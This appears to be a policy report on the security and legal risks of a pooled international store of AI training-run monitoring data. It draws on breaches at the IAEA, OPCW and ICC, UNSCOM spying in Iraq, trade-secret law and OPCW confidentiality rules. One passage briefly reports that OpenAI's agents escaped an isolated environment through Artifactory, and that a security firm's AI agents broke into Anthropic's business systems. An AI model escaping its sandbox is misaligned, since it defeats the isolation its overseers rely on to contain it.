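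An inspector and a saboteur need partly different information. Country Q has to know whether anyone in Country P exceeded a compute limit to enforce it, but to attack a training run it has to know where the run is and when it will finish. A data store could tell members only whether the limit was exceeded, which would keep some of the calming effect and remove much of the help to an attacker. But Q would then have to trust whoever gave the answer, because it could not redo the analysis itself as a member of the test ban system can.

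### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas in which rivals might cooperate: research on verification, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and methods for evaluating models. For each, they asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI generally, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

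They judged verification research and protocols to be the easier areas. Finding a way to prove how much compute a run used probably doesn't improve anyone's models, and protocols mostly record what all sides already know.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a partner could train harmful models on a joint computing cluster or hide a backdoor in it. Evaluating a model can require techniques for getting its best possible performance, and these may be useful outside the test. For example, asking models to think step by step greatly improved their results on many tasks. A store would avoid revealing such techniques if it recorded only "Safety evaluation: complete" and not the test methods.

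These findings suggest that rival states could design a reporting form for a pooled store together at little risk, and that most of the danger would come from the data they enter in it. To design the form, they could agree on the units for compute, on which fields to include and on what counts as an incident, which Bucknall and colleagues propose as a subject for cooperation.

Checking the entries also brings risks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems and weaknesses in its hardware. A state that helped to develop the verification tools might also hide a flaw in them and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find such flaws.

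In the early 1960s the United States gave its Cold War rival, the Soviet Union, basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Modern AI hardware is much harder to explain without revealing secrets, and export controls may restrict what a state can share about it.

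The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, is a closer model for a store of monitoring data. It fixed the sensors' resolution in advance, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. A store could likewise fix how much detail each record contains and let the contributing country check the record before any rival reads it.

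## How well have international bodies kept the secrets they hold?

A country that checks its records before handing them over still has to trust the secretariat to keep them safe. Other international bodies have had mixed success at this. Hackers have broken into several of them, and the United States used a UN inspection commission in Iraq in the 1990s to gather intelligence for itself. Some of the hackers, though, got only contact details or job applications, which are much less sensitive than an inspector's files.

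### Break-ins from outside

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 scientists connected with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The group wanted them to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). The agency told reporters that the data came from an old server it had shut down some time before, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012), but Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) reports that nobody had wiped the server.

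Parastoo later said it also had confidential material. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist quoted in The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*, thought the stolen data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy, not inspections.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had a similar incident in January 2025, when someone using the name Natohub offered its data on a website popular with cybercriminals. ICAO's *Update-2* confirmed that the claim involved about 42,000 job application records and that 11,929 people were affected. The oldest applications dated from April 2016, so ICAO had kept them for almost nine years. According to BusinessWorld, ICAO said the intruder had reached only the recruitment database and no system related to aviation safety. TechRadar's *International Civil Aviation Organization investigating possible records data breach*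 (2025) mentions that hackers had also got into ICAO in 2016.

In January 2022 the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had accessed much more sensitive data, on more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war, disaster or migration. The hackers had been in its systems for about seventy days. They got in through a software flaw because the Red Cross had not yet installed an available fix.

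In April 2018, Russia tried a more direct method against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which was helping to investigate the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Four Russian agents arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers, DutchNews.nl (2018) reported. They hired a car and parked it at the hotel next door to the OPCW, with the boot facing the building. They had hidden an antenna and equipment in the boot to intercept the OPCW's wifi and log-in codes, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russia cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog* (2018).

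Dutch intelligence officers had been watching the Russian agents the whole time. They stopped the operation on 13 April with British help, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. They also found a receipt for the agents' taxi from a military intelligence base in Moscow to the airport. The Dutch said the agents had not breached the OPCW's security.

Russia is entitled to information from the OPCW as a member, but it still sent a team to hack the organization. A rival state with official access to part of a store of AI monitoring data might likewise try to steal the rest.

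The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, has been a frequent target. In September 2023 its monitoring system detected a serious intrusion. The ICC (2023) investigated with help from the Dutch government and outside experts, and concluded that it was espionage. The Court could not say who was responsible and did not disclose whether the intruders took anything sensitive, according to Rappler's *War crimes tribunal says September cyberattack was spying attempt* (2023). In June 2025 the ICC (2025) announced that it had detected and contained a second sophisticated attack.

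### Leaks by staff

Spies can also seek jobs inside these bodies. In 2022 a Russian agent posing as a Brazilian intern nearly got into the International Criminal Court, according to *ICC says cyberattack was espionage attempt*. Some staff leak out of conviction, as someone at the OPCW apparently did in 2019 with an internal document about a suspected chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma.

Many staff of international bodies have worked for their own governments and expect to do so again, and these governments may ask them for favours. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, made its inspectors sign a contract never to tell their governments what they found. The contract did not always work. According to the NZ Herald, former inspector Åke Sellström told Swedish television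 that one colleague made too many copies of documents, and that others went to their embassies at night although they weren't really allowed to.

Iraq apparently had informants too. According to *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), UN officials suspected Iraqis working at the UN of passing on the inspectors' movements.

### How the United States used the inspectors in Iraq

UNSCOM depended on governments for almost everything. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* explains that governments lent UNSCOM nearly all of its staff and kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent it a spy plane and crew and gave it satellite photographs.

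In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and described how Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes. The units that hid them also guarded Saddam, so anyone eavesdropping on those units to find weapons would also learn how to find him.

According to Lynch, UNSCOM inspectors began using scanners in February 1996 to pick up the units' radio and mobile phone calls. Accounts differ on whether Israel or the United States supplied the scanners. British and Israeli analysts helped interpret the recordings. Scott Ritter, who led the team, said it threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety.

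The inspectors carried the scanners in backpacks, and by the end of 1997 their chief, Richard Butler, was worried about what would happen if the Iraqis searched one. The British were tired of thousands of hours of tape, 99 percent of it useless, and the American National Security Agency (NSA) offered to automate the work. In March 1998, according to Time, American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and hid listening devices in ordinary-looking objects. The devices sent their signals by satellite to the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, where computers searched the conversations for key words.

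The United States now had all the recordings, and UNSCOM had only what the Americans chose to pass on. It isn't clear how much that was. Ritter said the Americans had not briefed the team once by the time he resigned in August. According to press reports cited in Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Americans gave Butler and his American deputy the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Butler denied that he had let the United States take over. Even on the more favourable account, UNSCOM couldn't check what the Americans had left out.

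American officials admitted to Time that the recordings contained details useful for tracking Saddam's guards and choosing bombing targets, though they called the help modest. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, hitting several organisations the inspectors had been studying and the home of the man who ran both the concealment and Saddam's security. Lynch found it unclear whether the recordings had guided the choice of targets.

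A second operation, if the reports are right, was a plainer abuse. In 1996 UNSCOM installed equipment to send pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, summarises a Washington Post report that the American technicians who installed and ran it had hidden antennas inside. These picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's job. The spying went on for three years, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

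The American government confirmed that it had installed the first set of listening devices and said UNSCOM had asked for them. It would not comment on the hidden antennas, so the account of them comes from unnamed officials. Butler and his predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, denied knowing about any such operation. In 2002 Ekéus said that the United States had wanted to know where Saddam was hiding, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*.

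These stories came out in early 1999. Iraq had already banned inspections the previous August, so they can't have caused the ban, but they did help to end UNSCOM. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, links the allegations of spying to the decision to replace UNSCOM. Its successor, UNMOVIC, didn't start inspecting until late 2002. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq worked on banned missiles during the years without inspectors.

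The United Nations (2000) plan for UNMOVIC was largely an attempt to prevent this from happening again. The UN would employ most of the staff, and they could not take instructions from any government. Governments could give intelligence to the commission, but only to its chairman and one small office, and they would get none in return. Staff could see material in the central database only if they needed it for their work.

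The Institute for Science and International Security accepted the case for independence but thought the ban on giving any information back was a mistake. When inspectors found a suspicious machine, they used to ask the country that had supplied it for more information, which meant revealing what they had found. The staff of an AI data store would have the same problem if they found an undeclared batch of chips at Eastmoor and wanted to ask the exporting country who had bought them.

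UNMOVIC warns that many lessons from Iraq may not apply elsewhere, because Iraq accepted inspections after losing a war. States would presumably choose to join a shared store of AI monitoring data. But much of the relevant expertise is in American and Chinese companies, and a new secretariat would be tempted to borrow staff and equipment, as UNSCOM did.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

After an Iranian nuclear scientist was killed in January 2012, Iranian diplomats suggested at the UN that the killers might have used information from the IAEA's interviews with scientists. In 2025 Iran accused the agency of passing information to Israel. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency that July, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

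The killing, the bombing and the suspension all happened, but the leak is only an allegation. Nobody has confirmed it as American officials confirmed part of the UNSCOM story. Israel could have identified the scientists through its own spies or from published research. In the one proven theft of scientists' details from the agency, in 2012, the thieves wanted to pressure Israel.

Still, a false accusation can do a lot of damage. A state that wants to stop reporting its training runs could make the same complaint about a store of AI monitoring data, and the secretariat would find it hard to prove that it hadn't leaked anything.

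### The thefts nobody hears about

Known cases probably include too many hackers who advertise their thefts and too few intelligence services, which don't. The public learned of the thefts at the IAEA and ICAO because the thieves advertised them. The Dutch government waited almost six months before making the Russian operation public, on the day it briefed the OPCW's head (UN News, *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack*). If the hidden antennas in Baghdad were real, they stayed secret for three years. *Surveillance and interference* (Abraham and Rapoport, 2024) alleges that Israel, which is not a member of the ICC, spied on the Court for nine years to obstruct a war crimes investigation.

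Successful secrecy is just as hard to observe. Since 1997, chemical companies have submitted declarations about their plants to the OPCW through their governments. None of the cases above involves a theft of those declarations, which is mildly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how often such thefts become public. If the public eventually learned of about one in five, three separate thefts would all remain unknown to the public about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

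Chemical declarations may also be less tempting to steal than AI monitoring data. A company that stole a declaration would learn about a competitor's plant, while a government that stole the records of every large training run would learn about an entire industry and would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Would the data be safer with the developers?

AI developers also suffer breaches. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights (parameters), source code or conversations. Anthropic added that Cathedral had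 overstated the risk.

The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. If the accusation is true, encryption would not have helped, because the target was what people said in a meeting.

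So it would be wrong to compare a leaky international store with perfectly safe companies. But the store wouldn't replace the companies' own records, because Fenwold would still need its logs. Suppose there are ten developers and each has a 5 percent chance per year of losing its training records to a thief. On average, half a developer's records leak each year. Now add a store that holds copies of everything and also has a 5 percent chance of a breach. It adds another half on average, which doubles the total, and the thief gets all ten at once. To add no more than a tenth to the original risk, the store would have to keep its own chance of a breach down to 0.5 percent. **The store has to be much safer than the developers, not just as safe.**

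These numbers are invented, and a store that held only a few fields would lose less in a breach than a developer would. But few international bodies could honestly promise to be ten times as secure as the companies that supply their data.

### Which safeguards answer which case?

Most of the cases had fairly ordinary weaknesses. An isolated network has no connection to the internet or the office wifi, so an attacker with an antenna in a car can't reach it. Separate keys require two officials, preferably from different countries, to act before anyone can open a file. Access logs record who read what and when. Short retention means deleting records, including old copies, once nobody needs them.

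| Case | Weak point | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 2012 | A retired server still held data | Short retention, including wiping old machines |
| ICAO, 2025 | Almost nine years of job applications in one database | Short retention |
| Red Cross, 2022 | A fix not installed in time | Faster fixes and an isolated network |
| OPCW, 2018 | Wireless signals within range of a car park | Isolated network |
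| ICC intern, 2022 | A false identity | Background checks and separate keys |
| UNSCOM inspectors copying files | People with permission to read them | Access logs and limits on copying |
| UNSCOM eavesdropping | One member state held all the recordings | Analysis by the body's own staff |
| UNSCOM cameras | One member state supplied and ran the equipment | Independent purchase and inspection of equipment |

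None of the four standard measures would have stopped the United States in Baghdad, because the UN had invited the Americans in. A store of AI monitoring data would therefore need its own technicians, or mixed teams in which no single state's technicians work on the equipment alone.

A body holding pooled AI monitoring data would also have to choose its suppliers carefully. The ICC relied on American technology when the United States imposed sanctions on it, and it now has to reduce that dependence (Anderson 2026, *US sanctions*). China would be very unlikely to send its training records to a store running on American cloud servers, as would the United States if the servers were Chinese.

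AI makes ordinary break-ins more likely. Searching software for unknown flaws used to take scarce experts a long time, but AI agents can now do much of it, so a criminal group with modest resources can try attacks that once needed an intelligence service. Attackers can also use AI to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack before slower organisations have installed the fix. Human attackers exploited such a delay at the Red Cross.

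The secretariat can use the same tools to find flaws in its own systems, but it has to wait for suppliers to fix the software it buys, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

Isolation is also hard to achieve. OpenAI's agents escaped through the software repository Artifactory from an environment that was meant to be isolated. Staff at an isolated data store would have to check software updates and carry them in by hand, which is slow and tends to delay fixes.

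If break-ins become more likely, the secretariat has reason to keep less data. Once inspectors have confirmed Fenwold's total compute, the secretariat could delete the log of interruptions and keep the total. It could also delete the technical details of a software flaw once every affected company has installed the fix. But nobody could then check the deleted records if a government later accused Fenwold of cheating.

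## What legal protection could a developer count on?

Even good security sometimes fails, and a developer whose records leaked would want compensation, or at least a way to stop competitors from using the records. The developer's legal position changes as a record moves from the company to its government and then to the international body, and it is weakest once the international body holds the record.

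Ordinary trade-secret law covers Fenwold's training-run record while only Fenwold holds it. Under a definition American courts have long used, a trade secret is information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who don't have it. Fenwold could sue an employee who sold its log of interruptions, and usually a rival that knowingly bought it. It couldn't claim Eastmoor's location as a secret, because that is public. It would also lose its rights in a secret if it told someone who had no duty to keep it. Fenwold therefore needs everyone who later receives the record, starting with its own government, to have that duty.

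### What governments promise

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. Under its second paragraph, officials may request only data they strictly need, and they must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*).

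Source code gets extra protection. Under a rule reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, regulators can see the code of a high-risk AI system only if they need it to check that the system complies and other tests have proved insufficient.

A critic at Oxford Law Blogs (2025) thinks Article 78 protects companies too well, because the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and a company can often obstruct a regulator just by claiming that something is confidential. A rival state waiting for proof of compliance would object to this, though Fenwold might welcome it.

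Article 78 also allows the EU to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. It covers foreign regulators but doesn't mention international organisations, so the EU would probably need a new law or treaty before it could send Fenwold's record to a pooled store. If an EU official leaked the record before it was sent, Fenwold could sue, because the EU's treaties require the EU to pay for damage that its institutions and staff cause in their work. Fenwold would have to prove that there was a serious breach and that it caused the loss.

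In the United States, the closest existing rules concern incident reports. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The description of the incident can be short. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*, so a competitor can't get a copy through a records request.

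Other officials can receive a report, though. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies as possible recipients. Officials must consider the risk to the developer's trade secrets before sharing a report, but they may still share it. The list includes no foreign government or international body, but the federal government could perhaps pass a report on to one under its own rules.

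SB 53 also requires large developers to publish some of their safety policies, but lets them redact trade secrets. The law firm ZwillGen warns developers not to redact so much that the document becomes useless.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require incident reports within 72 hours. California's exemption can't protect a copy of a report held in New York, so a developer reporting there would have to rely on New York's rules. The state's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets.

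### When a government breaks its promise

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets.

Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data before it could sell a pesticide. It had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that the EPA could publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' products, and Monsanto sued. The Court decided that Monsanto's protection depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted each set of data.

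| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about this kind of data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that Monsanto had marked as trade secrets, if the EPA agreed | Yes, unless Monsanto received fair compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with many disclosures allowed | No |

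In the middle period, Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, because the government had explicitly promised it. After 1978 the company knew that the EPA might disclose its data and chose to submit it anyway in return for permission to sell its products.

Suppose Fenwold, an American company, files a record in 2027 under a law that promises secrecy. In 2029 the United States joins a pooled store, and Congress orders agencies to send the store every record, old and new. Fenwold might have a claim over the 2027 record but probably not over one it files in 2030. A government can avoid most such claims by announcing the sharing in advance.

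Monsanto got something valuable in exchange for its data. If Fenwold had to report every large training run and got nothing in return, it could reply that it had never agreed to such a bargain.

Fenwold would also have to show a loss. The Court reasoned that a trade secret's economic value lies in the competitive advantage of having exclusive access to it. Fenwold would keep most of that advantage if the store kept the record secret, so a court might well find no taking until the record leaked. Monsanto could at least point to the $23.6 million it had spent. Fenwold's record costs almost nothing to produce, so the size of its claim would depend on what rivals had gained from reading the record, which is much harder to prove.

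Fenwold probably couldn't use *Monsanto* to stop the transfer either. A lower court had barred the EPA from using the new rules, and the Supreme Court overturned that order because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards. Compensation would do little for Fenwold if a competitor had already changed its plans.

A separate federal law, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. This protects Fenwold against a dishonest official, but not against a transfer that Congress has authorised. The Court also refused to treat the Act as a promise of confidentiality.

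### Inside the international body

Once the record reaches the secretariat, Fenwold normally can't sue whoever holds it, because international bodies usually have immunity from lawsuits. The 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations, a common model, protects the UN from every form of legal process unless the UN waives its immunity. The convention also makes the UN's archives inviolable, so the police can't search them and a court can't order the UN to hand them over.

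Inviolable archives would help Fenwold if a competitor sued it and demanded the record from the secretariat. But inviolability would prevent Fenwold from demanding the secretariat's access logs, which might be the best evidence of who leaked the record. It also wouldn't stop hackers.

Immunity prevents a court in Country Q from ordering the secretariat to reveal Country P's records, and it keeps a host government from using lawsuits to pressure the staff. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización*, an article by a former legal adviser to the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, concludes that the OPCW has protected its immunities without legal conflicts. A developer should not expect a sympathetic judge to make an exception to this immunity.

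Fenwold would instead have promises between states and the international body. INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It can give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it for safeguards work, and it can publish summaries if the board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

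The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, also requires a strict system to prevent disclosure. The system must include rules for handling information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches. The board reviews it periodically.

Neither document gives a company a way to claim compensation from the agency. The model agreement does cover claims between a state and the agency over damage from safeguards, and requires that they be settled under international law. Fenwold's government could therefore try to bring a claim, but only if it chose to.

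The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI because it sends inspectors into a large private industry. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) allows the organisation to require only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. As far as possible, staff must handle and store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. The OPCW also has a system of classification levels.

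Much of this would suit a store of AI monitoring data, but the rights belong to states. A state can designate information about itself as confidential, and the OPCW can release any information if the state it concerns consents. Under the same rule, Country P could agree to publish Fenwold's record without asking Fenwold, unless Country P's own law prevented it. The OPCW also routinely gives every member the declarations that states submit about their chemical industries. If the AI store worked in the same way, Fenwold's record would soon reach many governments, each with its own secrecy laws and risk of leaks.

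The Annex bars OPCW staff from revealing confidential information even after they leave. They also sign individual secrecy agreements that last five years after their employment ends. Most facts in a training-run record would be out of date by then, though an engineer might still remember a useful training method.

The penalties for breaching confidentiality are fairly modest. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2019) allows it to discipline current staff. It can also censure former staff, refuse to rehire them and withdraw benefits such as money from its staff savings fund. A rival company could easily pay someone enough to make up for these penalties.

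Criminal prosecution would be a stronger deterrent, but OPCW staff have immunity for their official acts. The Director-General may waive this immunity only if a serious breach has caused damage and it is clear who was responsible. Even then, some country's courts need jurisdiction to try the case. Before the convention took effect, a working group of the OPCW Preparatory Commission wanted states to study this problem. The present policy still leaves states to decide case by case whether their courts have jurisdiction.

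Even if a court convicted the employee, Fenwold couldn't recover its losses from the OPCW. The Annex says the organisation "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by its staff. *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* says this differs from the rules at other international organisations. The policy doesn't require states to compensate the victim either.

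### A commission with no cases

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission handles disputes about leaks. A state that suspects a leak first complains to the Director-General, who has to investigate. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should report on its progress. If the state is still dissatisfied when the investigation ends, it can ask for the Commission to meet. A company can't start this process, although investigators may consult company representatives whom their government has nominated.

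The Commission has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve as individuals and not as government representatives. It can consider a dispute between a state and the OPCW, or between two states that choose to use it. The OPCW's member states can also refer other confidentiality disputes to it. The Commission tries to mediate first. If that fails, it writes a report with nonbinding recommendations. Two states can get a binding decision if both agree to arbitration.

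The Commission has very probably never decided a dispute. The OPCW (2016) said that nobody had asked the Commission to mediate one since its creation in 1997. Melono (2024) welcomed the members to a practice exercise on an invented case and spoke of what they would do "if called upon" (*Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). The Commission held its next annual meeting in October 2025 (OPCW, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

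The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the OPCW has had no leaks. States may settle such matters quietly, or see little point in a procedure that usually ends in advice. A chemical company that suspected a leak would also have to persuade its government to accuse the OPCW, probably without much evidence.

### Making the developer's own government pay

When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress dealt with this gap by letting companies claim damages from the American government. The law, in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, covers property OPCW staff take without fair compensation, including confidential business information they reveal. It also covers torts they commit while carrying out the convention's work. The government can't use its immunity to block these claims.

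Suppose an AI treaty had a similar law and an inspector leaked details of Fenwold's run. Fenwold would have to give the government a year's notice before claiming compensation for a taking. During that year, American diplomats would seek redress from the international body or another country. Fenwold could then go to the Court of Federal Claims, where it would need evidence that, on its face, showed an inspector or other official had revealed its information without permission. If it did, the government would have to disprove the claim.

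This shift in the burden of proof is very useful to a company that can't see the international body's files, though the company still needs some initial evidence. The court must also consider how valuable the information was, how available it already was, and whether the same technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time. In AI, the last factor could greatly reduce the award, because if a competitor would have caught up within seven months anyway, Fenwold lost at most a seven-month lead.

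The law is meant to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The American government can sue a foreign country that told one of its nationals on an inspection team to do the damage and then refused to cover the cost. Companies can sue foreign firms that use the stolen information. An OPCW employee whose actions cost the United States money faces at least ten years of sanctions, including blocked assets and limits on bank loans. A foreign government that knowingly helped reveal the information faces at least five years of sanctions, unless the President waives them on national security grounds. Anyone who pays full compensation may get the sanctions lifted early.

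The compensation would be worth copying, but the sanctions on staff are harder to defend. They can apply to an employee who was careless, since the law requires only that the United States was liable for what the employee did or failed to do. Few experts would want to work for an AI secretariat if one mistake could cut them off from American banks. China would also have reason to object if the United States could punish the staff of a body meant to be neutral.

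Australia has chosen differently. One of its laws has a section headed "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization" (Australian Government, 1994). An American and an Australian developer could therefore lose the same kind of record in the same leak, and only the American one could claim from its government. To treat developers equally, an AI treaty would have to require every member to provide similar compensation.

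### What a similar law would miss

The American law was designed for inspections, where most of the risk comes from inspectors and other staff. A pooled store would have many more readers, so copying the law would leave large gaps in protection.

| How Fenwold's information gets out | Under the chemical convention alone | With a copy of the American law |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector sells it | Fenwold's government can ask for an investigation | Fenwold can claim from its own government |
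| Hackers steal it from the secretariat | The same | Fenwold may have a claim if it can blame careless staff |
| An official in Country Q passes it to a company | The same, and the Commission can give its opinion on a dispute between the two states | Fenwold has no clear claim, because the official works for neither its own government nor the international body |
| A rival works it out from data that it was allowed to see | Nothing, because nobody broke a rule | Nothing |

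The leak in the third row is one of the most likely, because officials in every member state would have good reasons to open the records. An AI version of the law would need to cover leaks by any government that received the data. Fenwold could then get compensation from its own government, which could try to recover the money from Country Q. Country P would also have a reason to insist on tight security before sending the record.

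Alternatively, the member states could set up a shared fund. With ten developers, a loss of $100 million each and a 5 percent annual chance that thieves copy the whole store, the expected cost is:

0.05 × 10 × $100 million = $50 million a year

If the chance is 0.5 percent, the cost falls to $5 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that states could afford to insure the developers' commercial losses. The larger figure is less than the $58 million that Fenwold's one training run cost. But no fund could repair the damage if a rival state used the records to sabotage a data centre or catch up in a military race.

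A fund could also pay without proof that a particular employee was to blame. For instance, it could pay each developer a fixed sum when a breach exposed certain fields, which would avoid arguments over what a competitor had learned. But the fund would not cover leaks that nobody discovers, and developers might push for large payments for records that were already almost public.

### What world trade law adds

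The TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), helps a developer mainly against a company that ends up with its secrets. Article 39 requires members to let businesses prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using their secrets in ways contrary to honest commercial practice. The information must be secret and valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A company can break the rule by acquiring a secret that it knew, or was grossly negligent in not knowing, had been obtained dishonestly.

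The United States and China both belong to the WTO. If Country Q does too, and an official there gave Fenwold's chip numbers to a local company, Article 39 would support a lawsuit by Fenwold against that company in Country Q's courts. If those courts refused to protect trade secrets at all, Fenwold's government could complain to the WTO, but Fenwold itself couldn't.

Article 39 also protects test data that companies must submit to a government to get a new medicine or agricultural chemical approved for sale. That rule doesn't cover training-run records, so Fenwold would have only the general protection. The international body isn't a WTO member and has no duties under the agreement.

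TRIPS also contains an exception for a country's essential security interests, and a government that had used Fenwold's record for a national AI programme would probably invoke it. In an ordinary lawsuit, Fenwold would still have to prove that its competitor had used the leaked record. The competitor could reply that it had estimated the number of chips from satellite photographs.

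## Who should be allowed to see which data?

Compensation comes only after a secret has leaked, but a data store can prevent some leaks by letting fewer people read each record. The three main bodies that monitor weapons agreements limit access to very different degrees. The CTBTO gives its members everything it collects on nuclear tests. The OPCW shares states' chemical declarations with every member but restricts much of what its inspectors learn. The IAEA keeps most of its data on nuclear sites to itself and tells its members its conclusions.

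| | CTBTO | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the data? | Almost nobody, because members share it by default | The state that supplied it, or the Director-General if OPCW staff produced it | The agency's staff, under rules that its board reviews |
| Who can object? | A state can withhold secrets unrelated to the treaty | Other states can ask for a different level, but the supplying state can refuse | A state can complain to the board |
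| What does a member state get? | Raw readings and bulletins | Declarations and general reports on inspections | Yearly conclusions, and reports on problem cases |

The CTBTO also lets outside researchers see its data if they sign a contract, but similar access to AI monitoring data would expose too many of Fenwold's secrets. The IAEA's approach would protect Fenwold best. Its yearly conclusion about a country with full inspections can be as short as a statement that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The AI equivalent might be "All of Country P's training runs stayed below the limit." Country Q couldn't check that itself, which would matter most to states without good intelligence services.

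### How the OPCW's levels work

The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) has three levels, based on how much damage a leak could do. A leak of "Restricted" information would harm a state, a company or the credibility of the chemical weapons treaty. A leak of "Protected" information could do substantial damage, and a leak of "Highly Protected" information would do serious damage. A general report on inspections might be Restricted, an unpublished production process might be Protected, and a list of a plant's customers and how much each one buys might be Highly Protected. Marrick Cloud's record of the 12,000 chips it rents to Fenwold is similar to that customer list.

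Officials also have to consider whether a leak would give one company or state a selective advantage. That test would be useful for AI. If every developer read Fenwold's log of interruptions, Fenwold would lose its lead in whatever the log revealed. A leak to only one rival would also let that rival gain on all the others.

The state that supplies information chooses its classification level. If the information arrives unmarked, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and consults the state. Other states and senior staff with a clear operational need can ask for a change. But nobody can lower the level without the supplying state's written consent, so a state could mark everything it supplies Highly Protected.

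This does less harm than one might expect, because a document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it, not who receives it. Every member gets the declarations, whatever their level, because under the policy members have "an unquestionable need to know" whether other states are complying. An AI treaty should copy this rule. If the level determined who could read a record, Country P could hide a training run from Country Q by marking the record top secret.

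### Limits on the secretariat's own staff

Within the OPCW, staff can read confidential files only on a need-to-know basis, regardless of seniority. Each job description specifies what the holder needs to see, and access to Highly Protected information requires written permission case by case. The Director-General has the final say on who needs to know what.

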